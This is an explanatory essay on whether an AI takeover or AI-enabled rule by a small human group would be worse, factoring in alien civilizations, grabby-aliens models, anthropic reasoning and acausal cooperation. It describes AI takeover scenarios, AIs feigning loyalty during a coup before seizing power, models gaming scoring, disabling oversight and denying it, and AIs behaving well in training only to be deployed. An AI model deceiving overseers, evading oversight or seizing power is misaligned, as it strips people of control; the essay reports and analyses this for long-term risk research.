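# How alien civilizations and acausal cooperation affect the ranking of AI takeover against human rule

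## The two outcomes and how other civilizations enter the comparison

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could put control of the whole world into very few hands. Writers on its long-term risks discuss two ways this could happen. In an AI takeover, AI systems whose goals differ from what their makers intended seize effectively all power. Under human rule, one person or a small group gains or keeps effectively all power with the help of AI. Most people would call either outcome a catastrophe, but it still matters which is worse, because a measure that guards against one can raise the risk of the other. For instance, keeping a powerful AI under the close control of a few people makes it harder for the AI to escape but easier for those people to misuse it. Most rankings of the two outcomes are based only on what each ruler would do with the Earth and with otherwise empty space. If other civilizations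 exist, some within reach and some forever beyond it, the ranking has to account for them too.

### What the two outcomes involve

Human rule in this sense would concentrate power more than any past dictatorship. Even dictators have relied on soldiers, officials and workers, and that dependence spreads some power through society. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how AI could remove that dependence in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They consider systems that surpass top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack. A head of state might replace soldiers and civil servants with AI that obeys nobody else. The chief of an AI company might have its systems build a hidden loyalty into each later generation, until the military deploys one of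 them. A handful of insiders might keep the best systems to themselves. After the coup, the new ruler could do without even close allies. Davidson and colleagues think that a coup in the country leading in AI could extend to the rest of the world, and that AI systems set to preserve the ruler's goals could make the regime last indefinitely.

The two outcomes can be hard to tell apart. A would-be dictator might stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal, and the coup could succeed for a while before the systems seized power for themselves. That case counts as an AI takeover because the long-run outcome depends on who ends up in control. The AI would also be misaligned, meaning that its values differ greatly from those its creators intended.

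### Why distant galaxies come into it

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* points out that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system. Whoever holds all power on Earth when large-scale space travel becomes possible would decide what happens to those resources. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Toby Ord (2021) calculates that, because the expansion of space is accelerating, a light signal leaving Earth today could never reach anything now more than 16.5 billion light years away. The sphere inside that limit is the upper bound on the reachable universe, the part of space that a civilization starting from Earth could in principle still travel to. It holds about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars, but that is less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can currently observe. Ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach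 only about a thousandth of the matter inside the limit. These figures assume the standard cosmological model, and Ord warns that they would need reworking if the expansion turned out not to accelerate.

Each year of delay shrinks the sphere's volume by only about one part in 5 billion, so a civilization could make up for a year's wait by using each galaxy better by the same tiny fraction. The settlers' character therefore matters far more than when they set out.

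The engineering needed to settle other galaxies is untested. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argued in *Eternity in six hours* (2013) that launching a project to colonize the entire reachable universe would be relatively simple for a civilization that already spans the stars. They started from a published design for a self-copying probe and a procedure for dismantling planets for material and energy. The research group Epoch AI, in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), treats their work as a rare example of its kind. It complains that almost nobody has estimated how long such probes would take to develop, even with a large workforce of advanced AIs, so the timing is far less certain than the physical limits.

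If settlement does happen, the first arrangement may last. The philosopher William MacAskill suggests in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that star systems might be much easier to defend than to attack, so whoever gets them first could hold them indefinitely. A ruler could also avoid the usual causes of political change by becoming immortal, designing subjects who approve of the regime, or giving an AI the permanent task of enforcing a constitution. The values of one ruler on Earth, human or artificial, might then shape billions of galaxies.

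### The debate without aliens

Davidson addressed the ranking itself in January 2025, in an essay that Forethought later republished as *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. He first compares the average AI with the average person, and thinks the AI is better. Evolution rewarded people for selfishness when they could get away with it, and ordinary life still rewards subtler forms of it. Developers, by contrast, reward a model for appearing nice and helpful, and can monitor its behaviour far more closely than any society monitors its members. Davidson also thought the AI models of the time seemed humble, cooperative and kind.

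Other evidence is less favorable. Models sometimes game a task's scoring instead of doing the work, and in published safety evaluations some have tried to disable oversight of them and then denied it.

As Davidson himself insists, the comparison should be between an AI that seized power and a human who did, rather than between the average AI and the average human. Agents that seize power are probably worse than the average of their kind, and this selection could count against the AI more. People know roughly how far human values vary, whereas the values of future AI systems might be almost anything, and a wider spread means a worse bad tail. Suppose, for illustration, that the goodness of human values follows a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, that AI values centre on 1 with a standard deviation of 3, and that only agents scoring below −1 seize power. The average human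 who seizes power then scores about −1.5 and the average AI that does so about −2.8, even though AIs as a whole have the higher average.

Davidson draws a graph of this kind and then partly retracts it. He thinks that whether an agent seizes power depends less on how good its long-term goals are than on whether it respects laws, property and other people's freedom. For an AI, the relevant trait is corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that training for corrigibility had failed, but only moderate evidence that training for good values had failed too. He also doubts that AI would care about things wholly alien to people, since AI and people would sort the world into similar high-level concepts.

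People willing to seize the world are more likely than others to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. A human may also be sadistic or vengeful, which an AI with strange goals would have no reason to be. MacAskill gives the example of a dictator who tortures enemies for entertainment, and adds that a dictator need never hear an opposing moral argument. But many ruthless people are ruthless because it helps them get ahead, and Davidson allows that such a person might behave better once firmly in charge of a world of abundance. He also expects an AI ruler to make fewer disastrous mistakes, including in acausal trade (mutual concessions between agents who cannot communicate but can predict each other), although a human who took AI advice might do equally well.

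He tentatively concludes that he is "honestly leaning towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad". But he worries that developers will train future systems mostly on automated tasks, rewarding them for getting things done. An AI trained this way might want little beyond steady progress and well-organized work, and might fill the galaxies with something humans would see hardly any value in.

A sufficiently capable AI with almost any long-term goal would have reason to behave well during training, because good behaviour leads its developers to deploy it. If future systems behave well for that reason, their conduct is little evidence of what they would do with absolute power, and it is very unclear whether an AI that had thrown off human control would retain the good values its developers tried to teach it. Davidson's case is much stronger if training instead shapes values fairly directly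 and fails mainly on obedience. Nobody has settled which picture is right, so the baseline ranking is uncertain even before alien civilizations enter the comparison.

### A third outcome, and three channels of value

A third possible outcome is that no civilization from Earth ever spreads into space. People could die out without leaving AI successors, or a human or AI ruler could choose to stay at home. The philosopher MacAskill thinks another civilization might then fill the space, whereas writers who ignore aliens treat this outcome as an empty universe. He personally estimates a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilization if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If none did, he thinks it around 50% likely that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos. If both chances were 50%, the space would stay empty a quarter of the time.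 This fits his remark that preventing extinction might be worth, for example, 75% less than it seems, if the replacements would be as good as humanity's descendants.

An AI takeover differs from extinction, even if it kills everyone, because the AI would probably build a growing civilization of its own. Calling either an AI takeover or human rule bad for the long run therefore means judging that the resulting civilization would be worse than the alternative.

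A ruler's choices can affect the value of the future through three channels: what it does with the space it settles (S); what it does to the civilizations it meets (M), by trading with them, fighting them or leaving them room; and what its choices imply for civilizations it can never meet (D). Distance separates M from D. On Ord's figures, two civilizations setting out today at nearly the speed of light could meet only if they started less than about 33 billion light years apart, twice the radius of the reachable sphere. Cosmologists generally believe that similar patterns of galaxies continue beyond every such boundary, perhaps without end, so there may be a great many civilizations that nobody from Earth will ever meet.

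The difference in value between the two outcomes is then

(S under AI takeover − S under human rule) + (M under AI takeover − M under human rule) + (D under AI takeover − D under human rule).

An argument about aliens changes the ranking only if it affects the two outcomes differently, because anything that adds the same amount to both cancels. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI takeover is worth 30 and human rule 50, and that aliens would create value worth 20 in the same space if nobody from Earth took it. Measured against that third outcome, AI takeover gains 10 and human rule gains 30. Both look less valuable than before, but the gap between them is still 20. Such a consideration can matter a good deal to someone choosing between work on preventing extinction and work on who holds power, but it gives no reason to change one's mind about which ruler is worse. However, if human rulers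 were more likely than AIs to attack the aliens they met, M would differ between the outcomes and the ranking might change.

### Choices as evidence: the twin prisoner's dilemma

No signal or ship will ever pass between the civilizations concerned, so whether D is a mistake depends on a dispute in decision theory, the study of rational choice. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best expected effects. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news, counting what it indicates about things it does not cause, such as the choices of similar agents.

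The two theories lead to different choices in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect without knowing what the other does. The second player is the first one's twin, alike in character and reasoning. The payoffs below list the first player's result, then the twin's.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
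| **First player defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A causal theorist reasons that nothing they do can change the twin's choice. If the twin cooperates with probability q, cooperating yields 3q on average, and defecting yields 4q + (1 − q), or 3q + 1. Defecting is therefore better by exactly 1 for any q. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a good decision on this view aims at a good outcome rather than at evidence of one.

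An evidential theorist treats their own choice as evidence that the twin will probably do the same thing. Let p be the probability that the two choices match. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 3p, and defecting has an expected payoff of p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 3p, so cooperating is better when p is greater than two thirds. At p = 0.9, cooperating yields 2.7 and defecting yields 1.3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise explains that probabilities conditional on the act favour cooperating, while causal probabilities favour defecting.

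The case for cooperating here depends entirely on the likeness between the players. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, David Lewis (1979) called simulation the predictive process "par excellence", meaning that one builds a replica of a person, puts it in the same predicament and watches what it does. A twin is such a replica, though usually an imperfect one, and the less alike the players are, the closer p falls to the point where cooperating stops being good news.

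Two civilizations that can never make contact might still cooperate if they reason alike and each could do something the other values. This is called evidential cooperation in large worlds. A strict causal decision theorist would set D at zero under both outcomes, because neither ruler can affect distant civilizations, so D would not change the comparison. For an evidential decision theorist, D depends on whether the AI or the human ruler has more counterparts among those civilizations, and on what that ruler would choose.

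## How much of the reachable universe aliens would otherwise settle

If Earth's successors never settle space, others, such as alien civilizations, may settle some of the region that Earth's successors would have settled. The replacement share is the fraction of that region those others would settle. Human extinction would leave the region empty for good if the share is zero, but would mostly change who lives there if the share is close to one.

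Informed opinions on the share differ widely. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (Maxime Riché, 2025) quotes a 2023 exchange between MacAskill and Ord. MacAskill thought one could reasonably assign a 90% chance to another technological species evolving on Earth after humans, and a 90% chance to aliens settling the star systems that humans would have settled. If those chances are independent, there is only a 1% chance that the space stays empty. Ord replied that humanity is more likely to be alone in the part of the universe it can affect. Both views depend on what one infers from humanity's own existence and from the fact that nobody has observed an alien civilization.

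### The grabby aliens model

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Robin Hanson, Daniel Martin and colleagues modelled expansionist, or "grabby", civilizations, which settle outward at a good fraction of the speed of light and keep others out. They assume that all such civilizations expand at the same speed, visibly change the space they hold, and stop only where they meet one another.

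The argument starts with Brandon Carter's 1983 proposal that dead matter must pass through a series of steps to become a civilization, and that some of these steps are hard, meaning that they would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing one hard step grows in proportion to the time available, T, and the chance of completing n of them in sequence grows as T^n. With six hard steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 2^6, or 64. Cancer researchers use the same mathematics, because a human cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to turn cancerous. The timing of cancers follows the predicted power law.

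On the rare planets that succeed, the hard steps and the time left over divide the habitable period into roughly equal parts. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, with 1.1 billion left, so a rough estimate of the number of steps, n, comes from setting 5.4/(n + 1) equal to 1.1, which gives about 3.9. Life took only about 0.4 billion years to appear, and using that interval instead gives 12.5. After adjusting for applying the rule to whole galaxies, Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a cautious middle value and 3 to 12 as the plausible range.

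With a power that high, humanity appears to be early. About 95% of stars live longer than the Sun, and some live two thousand times as long. A planet with more time has a far better chance of completing all the steps, so most advanced life should appear in the far future, around small, long-lived stars. With six steps, humanity is within about the first 11% of advanced life even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years. If some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, humanity is within the first 1%.

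Hanson and colleagues explain humanity's early appearance with a deadline. If expansionist civilizations will soon fill the universe, no later civilization can arise in empty space. Any civilization that sees an empty sky must therefore have appeared before the deadline, even if many more could otherwise have arisen later.

But at the time a typical expansionist civilization starts, others already control a third to a half of the universe in this model. In this model, we see no sign of them because they spread so fast. If one started a billion light years away and spread at three quarters of the speed of light, its first light would take a billion years to get here and its settlers 1.33 billion, ignoring the expansion of space. Observers here could watch it approach for only a third of a billion years, and after that no new civilization could arise here. At nine tenths of the speed of light,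 the interval shrinks to about 0.11 billion years. Few observers therefore live in the interval when a fast neighbour is visible but has not yet arrived. Speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit the empty sky badly, and Hanson and colleagues conclude that these civilizations spread at over half the speed of light.

The model has three inputs: the power n, a timescale for how often such civilizations arise, and their speed. Hanson and colleagues set the timescale by assuming that humanity's date is a typical starting date for an expansionist civilization, whether or not humans go on to found one. They think the evidence fixes each input to within a factor of about four.

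"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that expansionist civilizations now hold 40–50% of the universe, that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that Earth's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. If advanced life requires six unlikely evolutionary steps and civilizations expand at half the speed of light, the middle half of the simulated waiting times runs from about 0.5 to 2.2 billion years. With twelve steps and expansion at three quarters of the speed of light, it runs from about 0.2 to 0.9 billion years.

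At the density of galaxies they assume, a sphere containing 100,000 to 30 million galaxies has a radius of about 0.2 to 1.5 billion light years. Ord puts the outer limit of the reachable universe at 16.5 billion light years. Earth's successors would therefore settle well under 1% of the reachable volume before meeting alien neighbours. Those neighbours would eventually have filled that space anyway, so the replacement share would be close to one.

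Hanson and colleagues say the model is plausibly oversimplified. It also depends on expansionist civilizations being conspicuous. If they change their space only subtly, astronomers may have missed them, and we can't infer how fast they spread from the empty sky.

### The case that nobody else is there

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that ignoring uncertainty leads people to expect many alien civilizations. That expectation is why the more common reaction to the empty sky is to conclude that something must be hiding or destroying them. In the paper's toy example, the chance that a civilization arises at a star is the product of nine factors, each known only to lie between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should hold about 100 civilizations and would almost never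 be empty. But drawing each factor at random from its range gives an empty galaxy about 21% of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny.

Their real calculation uses the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate of star formation to the time a civilization remains detectable. How readily life begins is by far the least certain factor, and they give it a distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The mean number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way is 27 million, but the median is only 0.32. Before accounting for the fact that we have seen no sign of aliens, they estimate a 52% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that it is alone in the observable universe.

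Taking into account that we have seen no sign of aliens raises the first figure to between 53% and 99.6% and the second to between 39% and 85%. The ranges are wide because people disagree about what this absence rules out. Failed searches for signals from nearby stars add only a few percentage points. The high figures come from assuming that a civilization that travels between stars would have settled this part of the galaxy by now, and that none has.

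If there is a 39% chance that no other civilization exists, the expected replacement share is at most about 61%, and with an 85% chance it is at most 15%. These limits ignore civilizations that have yet to arise, including a later species on Earth. The 50 orders of magnitude are a judgement, however. When Sandberg and colleagues instead recombined other researchers' published estimates for each factor, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe was only 10%, before taking into account that we see no sign of aliens.

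Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argued in 2021 that the timing of evolution on Earth also suggests that intelligent life is rare. Humans appeared late in Earth's habitable period, as one would expect if the steps needed for intelligent life usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. This argument follows Carter's reasoning and is compatible with the conclusion of Hanson and colleagues, which requires only about one expansionist civilization per million galaxies.

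For the same reason, evidence about the Milky Way alone has little bearing on the replacement share. Schreiber (2025), in *Alien civilizations may be far rarer than hoped study suggests*, reports Manuel Scherf and Helmut Lammer's estimate that the nearest technological civilization in the galaxy could be about 33,000 light years away. But even if the galaxy held no other civilization, aliens from a distant galaxy could still settle it.

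### What humanity's existence is evidence of

Much of the disagreement is about anthropic reasoning, the study of what people should infer from their own existence and their place in space and time. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, contrasts two popular approaches. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in some group, called the reference class, which favours theories on which they are typical members of that group. Under the self-indication assumption, they should favour theories that made their own existence more likely in absolute terms, which in practice means theories with more observers like them.

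Suppose a vast region of space contains either one civilization like ours or a thousand, and both possibilities seem equally likely at first. Each guarantees that at least one such civilization exists, so under self-sampling our existence favours neither. Self-indication favours possibilities with more observers like us, so it makes a thousand civilizations a thousand times more likely than one. The estimate can only rise so far, because if expansionist civilizations were too common, they would have left no empty space for humans to arise in. Self-indication therefore most favours roughly the highest density that still leaves many places from which no aliens are visible.

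The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022) applies both approaches to a single model. It also covers a third, which is a way to decide how to act without settling the question of probability. If a thousand exact copies of a person are making the same choice, an evidential decision theorist can treat the choice as settling what all of them do. A total utilitarian, who adds up value across the universe, will then give a world with a thousand copies a thousand times the weight of a world with one. Someone who cares about the average quality of lives will not, because a more crowded universe also contains more lives to average over.

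The table gives the resulting weight on humanity being alone in the observable universe, under three starting assumptions about how common civilizations are. The weights in the first two rows are probabilities, while those in the last two show how far to act as if humanity were alone.

| Approach | Civilizations fairly common | Middle view | Civilizations rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-indication** | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
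| **Self-sampling, among civilizations that have not yet expanded** | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| **Acting for all copies, total value** | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| **Acting for all copies, average value** | 70% | 89% | 94% |

The choice between self-sampling and self-indication affects the figure far more than the starting view does. Moving from the middle view to the pessimistic one would raise the self-sampling figure by 7 percentage points, whereas switching to self-indication would lower it from 85% to almost nothing.

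The self-sampling row conflicts with Hanson's conclusion, although Hanson and colleagues implicitly use that assumption with the same reference class. The Center on Long-Term Risk report traces the conflict to a possible error. To estimate the number of hard steps, Hanson and colleagues treat humanity as typical of life on planets that stay habitable for about as long as Earth. To show that humanity is early, they compare it with all advanced life, including life on planets that last far longer. If they used the narrower group for both steps, humanity would not be especially early, and a deadline would have little to explain. Using the broader group for both would make humanity's position evidence against the combination of many hard steps and long-lived habitable planets that made it look early.

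So the dispute depends heavily on whether advanced life can arise around small, long-lived stars. If it definitely can, self-sampling also points to expansionist civilizations in humanity's future, as the Center on Long-Term Risk report accepts. Hanson and colleagues think that ruling out those stars assumes life must develop much as it did on Earth. Ocean worlds, for example, would avoid most of the cited hazards, such as solar flares and atmosphere loss.

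No experiment can show whether self-indication or self-sampling is correct. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that self-indication would undermine their result, but say it would equally undermine any other scientific finding that implied fewer observers. This is a serious problem for self-indication, because it lets a philosophical assumption override almost any evidence that life is rare. The decision-theoretic approach avoids the problem, because one can still believe that humanity is probably alone while basing one's actions mainly on the possibility that it isn't.

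### Estimates of the replacement share

Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* (evidential cooperation in large worlds) draws on an estimate he made in 2019. He started from a version of Sandberg and colleagues' distribution for the density of civilizations, ruled out densities at which aliens would already have reached the Milky Way, and weighted the rest by how many copies of humanity would exist at each density. He then simulated civilizations arising at random and spreading at 80% of the speed of light, and compared their arrival times with those of probes leaving Earth now.

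On average, Earth's probes arrived first at about 5% of the reachable universe. Without them, aliens would eventually have reached 64% of that space, and the other 36% would have stayed empty. The space that only Earth could fill is therefore 1.8% of the reachable universe (36% of 5%). Under other assumptions about when planets form and how long civilizations take to develop, the 64% figure ranged from about 50% to 80%.

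Under Hanson's model, aliens would otherwise settle almost all the space that Earth's probes would get. Finnveden's estimate of this share is lower because he averages over many possible densities of alien civilizations. At his median density, Earth's probes get only 0.5% of the reachable universe, and aliens would have settled practically all of that 0.5% anyway. At low densities, the probes get far more space, much of which nobody else would ever reach. These cases are less likely, but they involve so much space that they lower the average share.

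In his later essay, Finnveden rounds the space that only Earth could reach to a third of the space it would reach first, which implies a replacement share of two thirds. He then adds a possibility that the simulation had left out, that intelligence might evolve again on Earth after human extinction. If there is only a one-third chance that it does not, the fraction of space that stays empty is

1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9,

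or about a tenth. Counting a later species on Earth among the others, the replacement share rises to about 89%.

Finnveden thinks re-evolution is fairly likely because intelligence on Earth has increased quickly compared with the time the planet has left. The hard-steps argument is a reason for caution, because a hard step is defined as one that usually takes much longer than a planet stays habitable. If even one hard step lies between ordinary mammals and a technological species, the remaining 1.1 billion years would probably not be enough for a new civilization to evolve. Recovery would be even less likely if only microbes survived.

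Riché's best guess, in *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* (2025), is that others would take at least 84% of what humanity's descendants would have taken, which is close to Finnveden's higher figure. Under what he calls the civ-saturation hypothesis, people making decisions should assume that space-faring civilizations will claim most resources whether or not humanity founds one. Riché reviews published models of how common such civilizations are, including those of Hanson and colleagues and of Sandberg and colleagues, and then asks which of the possible universes a decision-maker should bet on. His figure covers only the amount of space. He treats the claim that others would create about as much value with that space as a separate hypothesis.

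The 84% depends on accepting at least a weak form of evidential decision theory, on which people's choices determine what their exact copies do. Suppose, as a made-up example, that two universes are equally likely. In one, humanity is alone and the replacement share is zero. The other contains ten exact copies of the decision-maker's civilization, and the share is 95%. A causal theorist who gives the two universes equal weight gets an average of 47.5%. Weighting by copies instead gives (1 × 0 + 10 × 95%)/11, or about 86%.

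But crowding also leaves each civilization less space to settle. If each copy in the crowded universe could expect only a tenth as much space, that would exactly offset having ten times as many copies, and the average would return to 47.5%. The Center on Long-Term Risk report's calculation for total utilitarians includes both effects and still assigns only 0.2% to being alone, so on its assumptions the number of copies matters far more than the loss of space.

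Someone who accepts self-indication or acts on behalf of distant copies can therefore reasonably use a working figure of two thirds or more for the share of the reachable universe that aliens would otherwise settle. Someone who rejects both has much less reason to expect aliens to settle it, and should expect them to settle little under Sandberg and colleagues' stricter interpretations of the absence of visible aliens.

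### Extinction, takeover and equal expansion

The replacement share matters a great deal when comparing extinction with an AI takeover. Suppose Earth's successors would be the first to reach 100 units of space, and the replacement share is two thirds. If humans die out and leave no successors, others eventually settle 67 units and 33 stay empty. If a misaligned AI takes over and expands, it occupies all 100 and keeps the others out. It would also presumably prevent any new species on Earth from building a rival civilization. Suppose also, for illustration, that aliens would use the space as well as humanity would and that the AI would do nothing of value with it. Extinction then loses 33 units of value and the takeover loses 100, so preventing the takeover is worth three times as much as preventing extinction.

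If AI and human regimes would expand equally, the share of the reachable universe that aliens would otherwise settle does not affect the gap between AI takeover and human rule, because both regimes would keep out the same aliens. A difference in their start dates would matter little. If Earth's settlers would meet their neighbours about a billion light years out, a thousand-year delay would reduce the volume they settle by only about a millionth.

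A ruler who never expanded would make a large difference, since others would then settle the 67 units. A human ruler might stay at home out of indifference or caution, and an AI might do so because it was designed to. Riché suggests giving early AI systems an active preference against settling space, which developers could remove later if the systems proved willing to accept correction.

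## Whether space is worth more under aliens, human rulers or a misaligned AI

A high replacement share makes an AI takeover look worse only if aliens would use the space better than the AI would. There is no alien civilization or AI takeover to study, so writers' figures for how well each would use the space are personal estimates. Most of these writers try to judge by cosmopolitan value, which gives no special favour to humans, so alien or artificial lives can count fully.

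### Rating the possible occupants

The most detailed estimates come from Nate Soares's *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022). Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He sorts futures into seven categories and gives odds for each, depending on who takes over space. In the alien case, a random species has built a superintelligence that faithfully pursues the species' goals, and it arrives tomorrow and takes all the space that Earth's successors could have had. In the misaligned AI case, humans build a superintelligence that does not pursue what they would ideally want.

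| Outcome | Meaning | Aliens: odds (chance) | Misaligned AI: odds (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong utopia** | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 1 (1.1%) | about 0 |
| **Weak utopia** | Less than that, but at least as good as filling space with splendid civilizations of merely human minds | 1 (1.1%) | about 0 |
| **Pretty good** | Worse, but at least as good as filling space with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 40 (43.5%) | about 0 |
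| **Conscious "meh"** | Worse again, but no worse than empty space, and with a lot of conscious experience | 20 (21.7%) | 1 (10%) |
| **Unconscious "meh"** | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 25 (27.2%) | 9 (90%) |
| **Weak dystopia** | Worse than empty space | 5 (5.4%) | about 0 |
| **Strong dystopia** | About as bad as physically possible | about 0 | about 0 |

"About 0" means a chance below 0.5%. Soares calls the numbers rough, unstable and off-the-cuff. He gives aliens about a 46% chance of producing a pretty good future or better, and a misaligned AI almost no chance.

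Soares also rates human futures. If humanity learned to aim superintelligence at what people would ideally want, he expects a strong utopia in nearly every case. If people never built superintelligence and nobody conquered them, his odds imply an 82% chance of a weak utopia or better.

Neither of these futures is a case of human rule. In the first, the AI serves what humanity would want on reflection, whereas a ruler could make it serve their own whims. The second relies on people being free to leave a failing society and found another. Soares sees a big chance that, without that freedom, humanity falls into a bad state and stays there. A ruler with an army of loyal machines could stop anyone from leaving, so Soares's optimism about people in general doesn't carry over to human rule.

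The percentages also don't show how much the categories differ in value. Soares guesses that value falls by a large factor at each step from humanity at its best, to humanity without superintelligence, to a random alien species, to a misaligned AI. A 1.1% chance of a strong utopia alone is worth about 1% of the best possible future, but a future could count as pretty good with far less than 1% of that value. Aliens might therefore often do well by today's standards and still average only a few percent of the best possible value.

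### Why evolved aliens might do better than a misaligned AI

Natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, but the creatures it produces want many other things that once served that end, such as company and the safety of their young. Soares expects evolved aliens to have gone through something similar, so he thinks they are more likely than AIs to care about at least some things that humans vaguely recognise. AI developers select systems for doing well at tasks that demand intelligence, and he thinks the resulting goals are much less likely to overlap with anything people value. An AI might best satisfy such goals by covering galaxies with one tiny repeated structure.

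He thinks rewarding AIs for multiplying in competition with one another would not close the gap, because AIs differ from living things in too many other ways. He is also unsure how many evolved species would care about outsiders. Human concern for strangers may have needed a particular history, in which people's success depended on more than their close relatives, nobody could calculate the exact benefit of each kindness, and natural selection had too little time to narrow people's sympathies again.

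Shared values can make a future worse as well as better. Aliens that are conscious themselves are far more likely to fill space with conscious minds, which might flourish or suffer, whereas an AI indifferent to minds would create few. This is why the table lists a 5.4% chance of a weak dystopia under aliens and almost none under the AI. Soares guesses that cruel, conscious aliens are fairly rare, but humans are the only technological species he can judge from, and some humans are sadists.

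He also doubts that most advanced aliens are conscious. He gives a 25–33% chance that many such species are sentient, and about a one in four chance that his thinking here contains huge mistakes. He imagines a time machine that takes random actions and resets the universe until some chosen result appears. The machine would achieve very complicated results without thinking or feeling anything, so great skill at steering the world does not require experience. Human consciousness might be an accident of human evolution. He is more confident about AI, and thinks it 90% likely that fewer than 1% of hundreds of independently produced superintelligences would be conscious.

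Soares gives aliens a 43.5% chance of a pretty good future even though he thinks they are probably not conscious. He thinks that people might, on reflection, value a species with a strange culture and a long history even if none of its members felt anything, and he guesses that this is the most common kind of alien. Someone who believes that only conscious experience has value should move many of the pretty good futures into the unconscious "meh" category, where most of the AI futures already are. That would remove much of the aliens' advantage.

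MacAskill holds nearly the opposite view about conscious AI. He put the chance that an AI takeover would lead to many conscious AIs at 80% or more in Toby Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Fin Moorhouse, another participant, pointed to octopuses, which seem conscious although their last common ancestor with vertebrates was a simple worm. Either consciousness evolved more than once or a very basic nervous system is enough for it, and either way it looks less like a rare accident. David Manheim answered that developers may find unconscious systems simpler and more useful.

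The octopus argument is some evidence against Soares's figure of 90%, although it only concerns animals that evolved. The time machine example shows that powerful unconscious agents are conceivable, but nobody could build such a machine, and a real mind can make far fewer attempts. Soares also leaves out the account of human consciousness on which his odds depend. Other people have little reason to adopt odds as extreme as his.

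Soares argues that a cosmopolitan can prefer human values to those of a random alien species. Cosmopolitanism, he says, is itself a human value with definite content, and does not mean averaging the wishes of every agent in the universe. If a powerful species were about to wipe out a gentler and less advanced one on a planet in its territory, a cosmopolitan would care about the victims even if the aggressors didn't. Aliens without that concern would create less cosmopolitan value than people who had it, although the aliens' own lives might count in full.

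### Whether favouring evolved minds is a bias

Aliens fare much better in another set of estimates. In the comments on Matthew Barnett's *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (2023), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that handing the universe to aliens would keep perhaps 50–90% of the value of human control, and an AI takeover perhaps 10–30%. He discounted aliens mostly because he was uncertain about their values, such as how likely they are to be sadistic or to lack empathy. The AI figure applies only to systems that have seized power, and he expects to feel better about capable AIs that have not. He said he had little confidence in his answers to these moral questions, and had spent about one working day on how an AI takeover compares with human control.

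Greenblatt and Soares rank the possible occupants of space in the same order but disagree enormously about how much their values differ. Greenblatt thinks space under alien control would be worth at least half as much as under human control. Soares thinks it would be worth several powers of ten less than the best that humans could do.

Greenblatt argues partly that aliens would be in much the same position as humanity, so he would not mind swapping places with them, and he gives little weight to any of his values that depend on accidents of evolution. He feels this less strongly about AI. His somewhat pessimistic example is a system that spends the equivalent of 100 million years predicting low-quality text and is then rewarded for results, which in practice teaches it to trick its overseers and pursue reward ruthlessly.

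Barnett suspected that preferring aliens to AI reflects a bias towards evolved or biological beings. AI systems learn from human data, and their developers will presumably try hard to give them human values, while aliens have had neither influence. Aliens may also have redesigned themselves and built their own AIs, which would make them even less like humans. To Barnett, preferring them to AI is a bit like preferring them to humanity's own genetically engineered descendants.

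The point about data is a good reason to expect an AI to understand human values, but an AI can understand a value without sharing it, as Barnett accepts. As in the debate over Davidson's essay, Greenblatt thought a successful takeover would be strong evidence that the developers had failed to give the AI good values, and Barnett disagreed.

Barnett's own figures for unaligned AI are surprisingly close to Greenblatt's. On a scale where aligned AI built immediately scores 100%, he gave unaligned AI 15% if built immediately and 25% if built in a century. But his scale is a poor guide to the value of distant galaxies, because it gives so much weight to people alive today and their communities that a century's delay halves the value of even aligned AI.

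In 2024 Barnett made a fuller case using total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by their total welfare. On this view, an outcome's value depends on how many beings have good lives or get what they want, and whether AIs share human preferences makes no difference in itself. Aligning AI with human wishes would therefore improve the far future only if aligned AIs were more likely to be conscious or to create other conscious beings.

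Barnett argues that an AI that wanted only paperclips might still feel satisfaction at making one, just as a person may enjoy owning a luxury watch. He also sees no clear reason why only aligned or only unaligned systems would be conscious, since both would learn from similar data.
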